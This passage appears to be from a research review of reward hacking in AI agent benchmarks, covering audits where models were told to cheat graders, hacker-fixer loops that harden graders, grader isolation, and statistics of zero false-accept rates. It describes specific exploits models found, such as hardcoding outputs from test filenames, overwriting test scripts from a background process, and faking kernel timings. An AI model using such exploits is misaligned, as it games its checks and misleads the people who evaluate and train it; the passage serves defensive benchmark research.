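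The hackable label is also biased towards easy tasks. Three of the 14 tasks received it only because the attacker had in effect solved them, and other models can probably solve tasks that one model solves while trying to cheat. Tests that check very little may also reject fewer correct patches, so part of the higher pass rate on those tasks could come from correct work.

A more direct check would run stricter tests on the accepted patches in both groups. If false accepts explain the gap, the share of accepted patches that are wrong should be clearly higher on the hackable tasks. The score comparison alone can't distinguish false accepts from the other explanations, so the 14-point figure is better treated as a reason to run this check than as a measurement of inflation.

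### Cheating on command-line tasks

A much larger audit covered tasks in which an agent works at a command line, for example to configure a server or recover a file. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public collections. The largest collection, SETA, consists of automatically generated tasks. They appended an instruction to each task telling the model to get past the grader without doing the work as intended. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and none could see the grader's code.

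Bercovich and colleagues identified 395 possibly hackable tasks from more than 40,000 attempts. They then attacked those tasks again, with more attempts per task, and confirmed that 331 were hackable. The second stage produced 3,632 exploit runs.

In about 62% of these runs, the submitted program passed every test but contained no real logic. One task asked for a script that reads diagnostic data from hard disks and reports their condition. The test files had names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so the agent wrote a script that used the names instead of the data. Another task asked for repairs to a script that copies disk images. The agent replaced the whole script with one command that gives the original file a second name. The tests compared the original and the supposed copy byte by byte, and they passed because both names referred to the same file.

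These exploits depend on the wording and tests of a single task, so they resemble Rajan's wrong patches more than BenchJack's nine lines. Fixing one exploit doesn't protect other tasks, and it may not even secure the task it was found on. On a task about configuring a virtual display, the attackers found three unrelated ways to pass, by faking the software packages, the running process or the program that reports the screen size.

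Unlike Rajan's June count, this audit had a reference check on each accepted run. A model judge read the run's log, its reward and the grader's output, and decided whether the agent had solved the task or exploited the grader. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) print the judge's instructions in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. A normal solution counts as legitimate even though the agent had been told to cheat. Copying answers from test data, tampering with the grader's inputs and submitting hollow programs count as exploits if they earn the reward. The judge must not label a run as both legitimate and an exploit.

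The check made a large difference for one of the attackers:

| Attacker | Exploit runs | Legitimate solutions | No reward | Legitimate share of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 630 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in almost half of the runs the grader accepted. Counting every accepted run as an exploit, as Rajan did at first, would have nearly doubled the model's exploit total.

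The researchers also checked the judge by hand in the first 49 environments where it had confirmed at least one exploit, and found no false positives. An environment is a task together with its files and grader. Even if those 49 had been a random sample, the result would still allow for errors in up to about 6% of the flagged environments. Because the sample wasn't random, the true error rate could be higher in parts of the collection that it doesn't represent.

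The papers report no manual check of the 1,216 runs that the judge called legitimate, so they give no estimate of how many exploits the judge missed. It may have missed some in long logs, because the end of a log was cut off if the whole log didn't fit into its input. Any missed exploits would make the published counts too low.

### Three counts from one audit

Three papers by overlapping teams report this audit, and each gives a different number of hackable environments.

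| | April 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable environments | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| Tasks audited | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Share | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| Hackable in SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| Hackable in the other four collections | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| Hackable in Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 14 | 13 | 47 |
| Exploit runs | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The two totals for audited tasks differ because some tasks belong to more than one collection. *Terminal Wrench* lists 108 such overlaps, so the total is 1,968 with duplicates and 1,860 without them. The June paper, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, divides a count without duplicates by the total with duplicates. Its share would be 17% if it used the smaller total.

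Neither later paper explains why the number of hackable environments changed. The drop from 331 to 323 is small, and merging a few duplicates could account for it, since the number of runs stayed the same. The rise to 409 is harder to explain. All of it comes from the four collections other than SETA. Their combined count doubled, and Terminal Bench 2.0 alone went from 13 to 47. The appendix of the October paper describes the same three attackers, the same total of accepted runs and the same manual check of 49 environments.

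Duplicates can't explain the rise, because the April figures for those four collections add up to only 107 even with shared tasks counted twice. The 3,632 exploit runs in April can't by themselves show that 409 environments are hackable, because they all belonged to 331 environments. The new count even exceeds the 395 candidates from the first stage. Zeng and colleagues must have used further attacks or a different criterion, unless one of the published numbers is a mistake.

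No one has published the reason for the jump from 15% to 53% for Terminal Bench 2.0, so it shouldn't be read as a change in the benchmark. These figures also don't apply to version 2.1, whose maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review. Roth and colleagues planted their loopholes in version 2.1 because they expected it to contain fewer unknown exploits.

### How the share grows with the attack

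The June paper's comparison is better documented because it reports several attacks on the same 77 Terminal Bench tasks with their original graders. The last three rows count only exploits that a model judge confirmed.

| Attack | Attempts per task | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original audit, three models | varied | 28 (36%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one set of attempts | 3 | 36 (47%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three sets combined | up to 9 | 51 (66%) |
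| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given known exploits | up to 24 | 77 (100%) |

The second and third rows show the effect of persistence alone. The attacker, its instructions and the tasks are the same, and tripling the attempts adds 15 tasks. If each attempt on task i succeeds with probability qᵢ, the expected share after k attempts is

$$H(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(1-q_i)^k\bigr]$$

As k grows, this approaches the share of tasks on which qᵢ is above zero. How quickly it rises depends on how the successful exploits are spread across tasks. With nine attempts per task, 35.7% of all attempts succeeded. If every task had been equally easy to exploit, about 98% of tasks would have been exploited at least once, but the observed figure was 66%. Some tasks must therefore be exploitable on almost every attempt, while others take many more attempts.

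Rajan's rounds follow the same pattern. If each attempt had an 18% chance of success on every task, three attempts would have succeeded on 46% of tasks. Rajan found only 29%, even though the later attempts could use the failure logs. Extrapolating from a single attempt is therefore risky. With the same first-round result, the final share could be 18% if the remaining tasks are sound, or close to 100% if they are just harder to exploit.

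The first row of the table shows that more attempts don't always find more hackable tasks. The original audit averaged over 20 attempts per task, with three models, but flagged fewer of these tasks than Gemini did in three tries. The instructions and judges differed. The June prompt included an instruction not to solve the task the normal way and a warning that a legitimate solution wouldn't count. Three attempts with that prompt were enough to hack 47% of these tasks, close to the 53% in the October count for Terminal Bench 2.0, so newer attacks are a plausible source of the jump in that count.

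Stronger attackers also hack a larger share of tasks. Zeng and colleagues gave three models three attempts at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks before any repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5 87%. These percentages are too high for the benchmark as a whole, because a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had already hacked all of the selected tasks. The three models can still be compared with each other, since they faced the same tasks.

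Knowledge of the harness had the largest effect. For the last row of the table, Gemini received descriptions of eight known exploits, one per attempt. Four of them came from the Berkeley team's April audit. All eight tamper with something the grader relies on, such as the program that starts the tests, which works because the agent and the grader share a container. With these descriptions, Gemini could hack all 77 tasks.

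This largely resolves the disagreement over Terminal Bench. The *Terminal Wrench* attackers saw only the task, mostly found weaknesses in that task's tests, and could exploit 13 or 14 of the 89 tasks. BenchJack read the harness and found one flaw that exposed nearly all of them. Even an attack on the harness can fall short at first. On OSWorld, the Berkeley team's exploit scored 73% in April and more than 90% in May.

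## Hardening graders and attacking them again, June to October 2026

When audits have found hackable tasks in a benchmark, maintainers have mostly repaired the graders by hand, one exploit at a time. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes an automated alternative in which one language model attacks a grader, another patches it, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. How well such repairs work depends on who attacks the grader afterwards and what that attacker can see. On one set of repaired graders from October 2026, one model succeeded in 12% of its attempts when it couldn't see the grader's code and in 63% when it could.

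### How the loop works

The June paper calls the three roles hacker, fixer and solver. Before the loop starts, the solver gets four tries at the unmodified task, and the loop skips any task it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker gets the task and an instruction to earn full marks without doing it. It has three tries, and on later tries it can read summaries of its earlier failures.
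2. **Patch.** The fixer reads the successful attack and the grader's code, then edits a copy of the grader to block the attack. If the hacker in fact solved the task, the fixer can say so and leave the grader alone.
3. **Check.** The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.

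In the next round, the hacker attacks the patched grader. The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails all three tries in a round.

KernelBench, one of the two benchmarks in the June paper, consists of tasks to write kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor. A kernel must give correct results, and its reward is its speed relative to a reference program. The original grader timed kernels with a Python function that the submitted code could replace, so a kernel could make the clock always return zero and earn an infinite speed-up. A fixer might block this by moving the timing into a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

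The June team extended the basic loop by letting fixers working on different tasks share patches to common code and letting the hacker read the grader's code. On one KernelBench task, the grader calculates speed-up by dividing the reference program's time by the kernel's time, so slowing the reference also raises the reported speed-up. The hacker exploited this by finding the reference program in memory and giving it extra work before each timed run, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Attackers without access to the grader's code did not find this exploit in 49 attempts.

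### Why the test attacks come from outside

The loop's own record can't measure how often the repaired grader accepts wrong answers. The loop stops when its hacker fails, so the hacker's final success rate is zero by construction.

One June run shows that this zero can be weak evidence of a robust grader. Its hacker couldn't read the grader's code, and its fixers didn't share patches. The KernelBench grader met the loop's criterion for robustness after two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the Gemini 3 Flash that ran the loop, still got past the grader in 20% of its attempts, and in 52% when it received descriptions of known exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as it had before the repairs (61% and 44%).

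*P2Patch* (2026), which uses a similar loop to repair security holes in software, draws the same distinction. When its loop stabilizes, this means only that no new bypass was found within the budget, so the paper takes its final measurement with test suites that were not used to build the patch.

Tests of hardened graders use three kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker has, besides the task and an instruction to cheat |
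|---|---|
| Unhinted | nothing more |
| Hinted | descriptions of known exploits |
| Grader-aware | the grader's code |

In June, only the hacker inside the loop could read the grader's code. Some of the outside attacks were given hints, which came from public reports that other teams had written before the loop ran.

### A grader that refused everything

The June team ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks, which all share one grader, and then examined the first task's copy of it. That task is matrix multiplication. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 133 hinted attacks based on 15 known exploits, 49 unhinted attacks and 49 honest solutions. The team scored the same programs with the grader as it stood after different rounds. An attack counted as successful if the reported speed-up was at least 12 times. Reusing the programs is reasonable because the attackers never saw the grader or its verdicts.

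| Grader | Hinted attacks accepted | Unhinted attacks accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed afterwards | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed afterwards | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final round, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, relaxed afterwards | 0% | 0% | 98% |

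The final grader stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution. To save money, the team had used a fixed reference solution as the solver on this benchmark. The reference doesn't use `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch function for adding custom GPU code, although the task instructions recommend it. Fixers disabled parts of Python that this function needs, and the loop kept the patches because the reference solution still passed.

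In round 11, a fixer happened to test a program that used the function, saw the program fail, and narrowed the patch. The grader then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Over the next two rounds, the loop copied the stricter version of the patch back from the patches shared between tasks.

After the loop ended, the team gave the fixer an honest program that the grader had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer removed two checks. One had broken `load_inline`, and the other ran each trial in a new thread, which broke programs that managed their own connection to NVIDIA's maths library. Without them, the final grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus 4.7's, and it still accepted no attacks.

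The round 5 rows show why the relaxation was necessary for measuring the graders as well as for using them. The raw grader from that round accepted none of Gemini's unhinted attacks, but once it was relaxed enough to accept honest work, it accepted 61% of the attacks. The raw grader from round 8 also accepted none, and it still accepted none after the relaxation. The attack rates before the relaxation couldn't have shown this difference between the two graders.

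The fixer hadn't seen the test attacks when it relaxed the checks, so the final attack rates come from a fair test. The rates for honest programs are a little less independent, because the team asked for the change after seeing honest programs fail. The attack rates of zero apply only to attackers without the grader's code, and they are based on 133 and 49 attempts. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

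### Terminal Bench in June

The team also hardened the graders of 77 Terminal Bench tasks, this time with a language model as the solver.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted attacks | 50% | 39% |
| Unhinted attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The hints were the eight tampering exploits that had together defeated the graders on all 77 tasks before the repairs. The most successful exploit runs a background process that waits for the test script to appear and overwrites it. It worked on 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% afterwards. The repaired graders still ran in the attacker's container, so the fixer was adding checks inside an environment the attacker controlled. On 92% of the repaired tasks, at least one of the eight hints still produced an accepted attack.

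Repairs could make graders easier to attack. When the hacker in the loop couldn't read the grader's code, hinted attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the repaired graders, compared with 52% on the originals. After a model judge removed attempts that had really solved the task, the rates were 51% and 43%. According to the team, this hacker never tried the kind of tampering the hints describe, so the fixer didn't block it and added new shell commands that the exploits could hijack.

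Acceptance of honest attempts fell by 11 points on these tasks, so the June paper's conclusion that the loop preserves solver performance does not fit them, though it does fit the relaxed KernelBench grader. For a task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The tests caught attackers who faked evidence of a finished calculation, but they also rejected honest programs that had added regularization, a common and legitimate change to the formula.

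Better tests can't fix some tasks. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Moving the grader out of reach

Zeng and colleagues put isolation first in their October successor. They run the reference solution in a disposable container, record which files it changes, and use that record to list the files that count as the agent's output. When an agent finishes a task, only the listed files go to a fresh container where the grader runs, so replacing the test program in the agent's own container no longer affects the grade.

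The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds with a hacker that can read the grader's code. The fixer can change the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files. A patch has to pass three checks:

- a review for changes that weaken the tests or alter what the task requires
- a replay of saved correct solutions, all of which must still pass
- a new attempt by a solver that sees neither the grader's code nor a reference solution

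GPT-5.6 Luna did the hardening on Terminal Bench. The three stronger models that had attacked the 102 original tasks then attacked the repaired ones, again with three attempts per task for each kind of attack. An attack counted only if GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, confirmed that it was an exploit. These are the results per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

| | Original | Isolated grader | After the loop |
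|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Hinted attacks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Grader-aware attacks | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solves | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation accounted for most of the drop in successful hinted attacks, because the eight hints, unchanged since June, depend on a shared container. After isolation, an attacker with hints did worse than one without, probably because it tried to exploit flaws that no longer existed. Testing a grader with an old list of exploits can therefore make it look safer than it is.

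Isolation hardly helped against an attacker that had the grader's code. Opus 5 submitted output files that exploited how the tests checked them. The loop blocked many of these attacks, but Opus 5 could still hack 72% of the tasks when given three attempts at each.

The gap between kinds of attack is even wider on KernelBench, where Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra for the hardening. The table shows Opus 5's results on all three benchmarks, before hardening and after the full process.

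| Benchmark | Unhinted | Hinted | Grader-aware | Honest solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | 70% → 12% | 95% → 5% | 99% → 63% | 93% → 91% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 93% → 0% | 68% → 0% | 98% → 81% | 99% → 98% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | 90% → 35% | 99% → 16% | 99% → 74% | 95% → 90% |

On KernelBench, Opus 5's attack success rate against the same hardened graders was 0% when it couldn't read their code and 81% when it could. The June result of zero doesn't show how well the graders resist attackers who can read the code, because the team didn't give the code to the outside attackers. October's KernelBench result with hints is also weaker evidence than June's, because the hints summarized exploits from earlier hardening runs rather than from other teams' reports.

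The checks on patches kept the honest rate up. Without them, the loop ended with a grader-aware rate of 57.5%, lower than the full method's 63.1%, but honest solves dropped to 71.2%. On a task to build an image classifier, one patch passed the replay of all 11 saved solutions. The new solver then wrote a correct program split across two files, but the list of output files included only one. The fixer added the missing file to the list and kept its new tests.

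### One repair compared with many

Collecting many attacks first and then repairing the grader once would use fewer resources. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the isolated Terminal Bench graders, collecting up to 15 successful attacks per task from at most 45 tries.

| Repair method | Unhinted | Grader-aware | Honest solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, isolation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks on the patch | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
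| One repair, without checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Loop after 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The full loop cost about six times as much as the single repair ($153 compared with $25 for 105 tasks), so its better final result could partly reflect the larger budget. But the loop was already ahead of the single checked repair after two rounds, when it had used at most six attack attempts per task, while the checked repair could use up to 45. The unchecked repair had a slightly lower grader-aware rate than the loop did at that point, but it lost ten points of honest solves.

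The rounds on one KernelBench task suggest why attacking after each repair is more efficient. The task was to compute averages over a large array faster. The first attack overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and then returned zeros. When the fixer blocked that, the hacker read the saved answers and returned them, and after the next repair it changed the reference program. After the fixer protected these files, the hacker returned correct results during the correctness checks and zeros during the timed runs. The fixer then made the grader check the timed runs too. Next, the hacker computed the correct result once and returned a stored copy each time, which worked because every run used the same input. The fifth repair gave each run a new input, the next three attacks failed, and the loop stopped.

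Once the grader checked the timed runs, the hacker had a reason to store the correct result. It would have had little need for that trick against the original grader, because returning zeros was easier and still worked.

Later rounds bring smaller reductions. Opus 5's grader-aware rate fell by 19 points over the first two rounds and by 14 points over the next 13 rounds, while its unhinted rate barely changed after round 5.

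### Patching whole benchmarks with BenchJack

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each of the ten benchmarks against BenchJack's exploit, then ran BenchJack again. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones that raised the share of hackable tasks again. That share ended below half its original value on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly vulnerable.

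Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary code patches can't fix a design in which the agent and the grader share an environment. The October ablations support this conclusion. Without isolation, hinted attacks on Terminal Bench still succeeded 82% of the time after 15 rounds of hardening.

On the four benchmarks where the first patch had helped, three rounds of patching and attacking cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero for OSWorld and WebArena. Wang and colleagues describe the four as more securely designed, although one of them, SWE-bench Pro, has a shared environment among its main flaws. They identified the four partly by how well the first patches had worked, so these results don't show what would happen with benchmarks chosen in advance.

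The zeros also come from the same tool that guided the patches, so they are closer to the loop's own check of robustness than to a test by an outside attacker. The loop has an attacker and a defender but no solver, and its published curves show only how many tasks BenchJack could hack, so a grader that rejected every submission would also score zero.

### Tests that failed the correct solution

Rajan tried a narrower repair on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had been marked for fixing based on an overall quality score. For each task, a model wrote new tests meant to block the patches that had wrongly passed. A model judge then read each test and decided whether it would reject the patch it targeted. The judge rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired.

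Rajan then ran 8 of the 24 tests that the judge had approved. One worked as intended. Six failed on the project's own correct fix, and one couldn't run in the form the model had written it. One of the six checked that a function decoded special characters, when the function's purpose was to encode them for web pages. The judge had reasoned correctly about what the tests were meant to check, but missed that seven of them were wrong or didn't run.

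In the next version, each new test first had to pass on the correct fix. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. Adding any of them to a benchmark would have made its grader reject the developers' own solution. When a test failed, the model wrote another, and with this retry the loop repaired 9 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan estimates that only 3 would have been repaired without retries. This figure is uncertain because it comes from applying the check afterwards to the tests from the first run. Rajan also reports the same 65 failures out of 105 for that run, although it produced only 87 tests.

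The 9 repairs are also less certain than the 65 failures. The check runs each test only on the developers' fix, and the judge still decides whether the test would reject the wrong patch. Running the test on that patch as well would show whether it does. A test that accepts the developers' fix can still reject a different correct fix, as some tests in *SWE-ABS* did.

Rajan later found that the attacker had in effect solved 3 of the 14 hackable tasks. If any of those 3 were among the 11, the loop was being used to block a patch that behaved like the correct fix, and no valid test could accept the fix but reject the patch.

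### One set of graders, many rates

After hardening, the three models that Zeng and colleagues used as attackers had very different success rates against the same 102 Terminal Bench graders:

| Model | Hinted | Unhinted | Grader-aware | Honest solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 7.8% | 49.3% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

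Someone summarizing the hardened benchmark could report any of the nine attack rates, from 1% to 63%, as its attack success rate. The most relevant rate depends on how people use the grader. The June team assumes that a model under evaluation never sees the grader's code, which suits a private benchmark. For a public benchmark, the grader-aware rate is more cautious, because a model with internet access may be able to look up the code.

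All these attackers had instructions to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman measured how often models exploit graders unprompted, using multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. Rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Hardening the environment cut the average from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Of the individual measures, protecting the evaluation from the agent helped most, cutting the rate by 41.5% in relative terms, followed by restricting access to files, at 36.9%. Since file restrictions also remove opportunities to cheat, the 0.8% reflects fewer attempts as well as a stricter grader, and isn't comparable with the attack success rates above.

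Each attack rate also needs a false-reject rate beside it, as the KernelBench grader showed. The honest rates in these studies are not quite that, because an honest attempt can fail through the model's own mistakes. They can still give an estimate if the model performs equally well before and after the hardening. Let p be the share of honest attempts that are correct. If neither grader accepts honest mistakes, each accepts p(1 − FRR) of the attempts, and p cancels:

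$$\frac{\text{accepted after}}{\text{accepted before}} = \frac{1-\text{FRR}_{\text{after}}}{1-\text{FRR}_{\text{before}}}$$

For Terminal Bench in June, the ratio is 65.2/76.1 = 0.86, so the hardened graders rejected at least 14% of correct attempts. The same calculation gives at least 2% for Opus 5 on Terminal Bench in October. It gives 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SETA, where honest solves fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The true figures are lower if the original graders accepted some honest but wrong attempts that the hardened graders rightly reject.

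Separating the two requires inspecting the refused work. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, used panels of model judges to inspect and run patched programs, and people reviewed the cases where a panel and the grader disagreed. The reviews led to new tests for incomplete repairs. They also revealed checks that depended on the structure of the reference patch, and the team replaced these with checks of the program's behaviour.

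## Why a zero or undefined rate does not show that a grader is safe

Several of the hardened graders had attack success rates of zero. A results table can show the same 0% whether a grader read and rejected every wrong completion, crashed on all of them, or was given none.

| What happened in the test | Accepted | Examined | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong completion reached the grader | 0 of 0 | 0 | nothing, because the rate is undefined |
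| The grader received 80 and couldn't read any | 0 of 80 | 0 | nothing about its checks |
| The grader examined 80 and refused them all | 0 of 80 | 80 | the rate is probably low for completions like these |

### When there is nothing to divide by

The false-accept rate is the number r for which false accepts = r × wrong completions. With no wrong completions, the equation becomes 0 = r × 0, which every r satisfies.

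If a strong model solves every task, there are no wrong completions to grade. An exploit test can also produce none if every exploit crashes before submitting anything, for example because a file it needs is missing. In both cases, a perfect grader and one that accepts everything would give the same results.

Ray therefore prints N/A when a denominator is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues write "not measured" in one of their tables for the same reason. They had five AI agents write 38 edits that ruined a piece of finished work, to test whether their checkers would detect the damage. None of the edits was harmless, so the checkers would have had zero false rejects no matter what they did.

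Common software handles 0/0 in different ways. Python stops with an error. The numerical library NumPy returns NaN ("not a number"), and the data library pandas leaves NaN out of averages by default. When a classifier accepts nothing, the machine-learning library scikit-learn by default gives a warning and reports a precision of 0, which would normally mean that every accepted answer was wrong.

A programmer may return zero to avoid Python's division-by-zero error, but this can badly distort an average. Suppose a grader accepts half of the wrong completions on 4 tasks, and the model makes no mistakes on the other 6. The average rate is 50% over the 4 tasks with a defined rate, but filling in zeros for the other 6 lowers it to (4 × 50% + 6 × 0%)/10 = 20%. Neither figure describes those 6 tasks, where the grader might accept no wrong answers or all of them. The average over all 10 could be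 anywhere from 20% to 80%, so filling in zeros gives the lowest possible value.

Zeros can also make a grader seem to improve when only the model has changed. Suppose the grader accepts half of the wrong completions on every task. If a weak model makes mistakes on all 10 tasks, the average rate is 50%. If a stronger model makes mistakes on only 4, the average falls to 20% because the other 6 tasks count as zeros. Adding up the counts across tasks before dividing avoids the undefined rates, but the 6 tasks without mistakes still contribute nothing to the result.

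### Completions that the grader never examined

Ray submitted 80 wrong tool calls to jsonschema, an open-source validator that checks whether data has a required structure. It accepted 0 of 80, but its coverage was also 0 of 80, because it couldn't parse any of the strings and so never checked a call.

In training, all 80 calls would have earned no reward, so the zero is correct for those exact strings. But it doesn't show whether the validator would accept the same mistakes in a format it could parse. Ray's naive tool-call grader, which could parse its inputs, accepted 87% of wrong calls.

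A zero rate is also weaker evidence that a grader is safe when the grader checked only some of the wrong answers. The SymPy-based maths grader in Ray's study refused 60 wrong answers but had checked only 36 of them.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four maths graders and prints N/A wherever a grader returned no verdicts. Otherwise, a grader that crashed on every input would get a false-positive rate of 0.0%. The paper gives one rate over all inputs and another over only those that received a verdict. One SymPy-based grader accepted 87.3% of the correct answers that Xin rewrote in equivalent forms, but 100% of those on which it returned a verdict. It returned no verdict for 634 answers written as sets.

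A false-accept rate that counts only returned verdicts can hide the hardest cases. In an early test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, 84 of 233 edited pieces of work were marked impossible to judge because 24 checkers used that label for empty or malformed work they should have rejected. The team dropped all 84 from its analysis and found a false-accept rate of zero on the rest.

Counting missing verdicts as rejections can make a grader look safer even though its judgment is no better. *TeamBench* (2026) tests teams of AI agents in which one agent checks the others' work. The checking agent gave no verdict in 942 of 2,025 runs, often because of errors in the surrounding software or because time ran out. The false-accept rate was 49.4% in the runs with a verdict, and it falls if the missing verdicts count as rejections. Reporting both rates and the number of missing verdicts avoids having to choose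 between the two ways of counting.

### Passes without a check

A grader can also return a verdict without examining anything. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) calls it a vacuous pass when a verifier accepts although a comparison it should have made was missing, bypassed or meaningless. Hill had written a program that checks evidence for claims about AI agents. An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, gave it a claim of 9,999 verdicts when the evidence contained 3. He replaced one evidence file with the word "null" and updated the file's checksum to match. The program recomputed the figures from that file, found no mismatch and passed the claim.

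Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects of this kind in their own catalogue of checkers. One checker for account books required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts it was supposed to repair.

Established benchmarks have similar flaws. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened existing graders before using them in a new benchmark. SWE-bench's grader gave full credit when it counted zero tests, in effect treating 0/0 as 100%, so a submission that did nothing could pass. The program that read Terminal-Bench's test results counted skipped tests as passed, which affected 35 of the 37 tasks screened.

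An audit of a grader can itself be a vacuous pass. As Hill notes, "nothing bad was found" means something only if the detector could have found something bad. The same problem occurs in hardware verification, where a rule that a system must acknowledge every request holds trivially if there are no requests. Hill cites a report from IBM that about 20% of formulas in a first verification run were true only in this way.

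The simplest control for an exploit test is to run each attack against the naive grader first. If the naive grader also rejects it, the attack may just be broken. The original KernelBench grader accepted about 82 of the 133 hinted attacks, so only the hardened grader's rejections of those 82 clearly showed that hardening had blocked attacks that had worked before.

Hill also tested the program's refusals by disabling, one at a time, the 112 places in its code where it could reject evidence. In 75 cases, all the program's tests still passed, so no test checked that those refusals worked. Fixing the known forgeries and adding tests for them hardly helped, raising the number of tested refusals from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. Writing a test for each untested refusal raised it to 112 of 119. This is one person's study of one program, but the method would work on any grader whose code is available.

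Seven times, Hill's own measuring tools reported success without measuring anything, and one of them returned a perfect score. One tool counted every error exit as a correct refusal, so a crash looked the same as a detected forgery. Hill therefore begins each run with a valid set of evidence, which the program must accept.

### How much a real zero rules out

Suppose the grader examined all n attacks and refused them all. If each attack independently has probability p of success, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

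$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If p were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a success. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Attacks, none accepted | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
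| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 133 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The loop in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* labels a task "robust against the current hacker" after three failed attempts. If the attempts were independent, a hacker with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all three about half the time.

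Even several hundred attacks can fail to reveal a false-accept rate high enough to matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines tests for harmful model outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for graders. If one prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful output, a suite of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding none. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. A grader with a false-accept rate of 0.1% would reward about 100 of every 100,000 wrong answers that a model submitted in training.

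The bound also assumes that the attacks are independent. The 133 KernelBench attacks were variations on 15 known exploits, and a patch that stops one version probably stops many of the others. If only the exploits count as independent, n is 15 and the bound rises from 2.2% to 18%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the average number of attacks per exploit (133/15, or about 8.9), and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks that use the same exploit. With ρ = 0.5, the 133 attacks are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, which gives a bound of 10.5%. ρ can't be estimated from these results because every attack had the same outcome.

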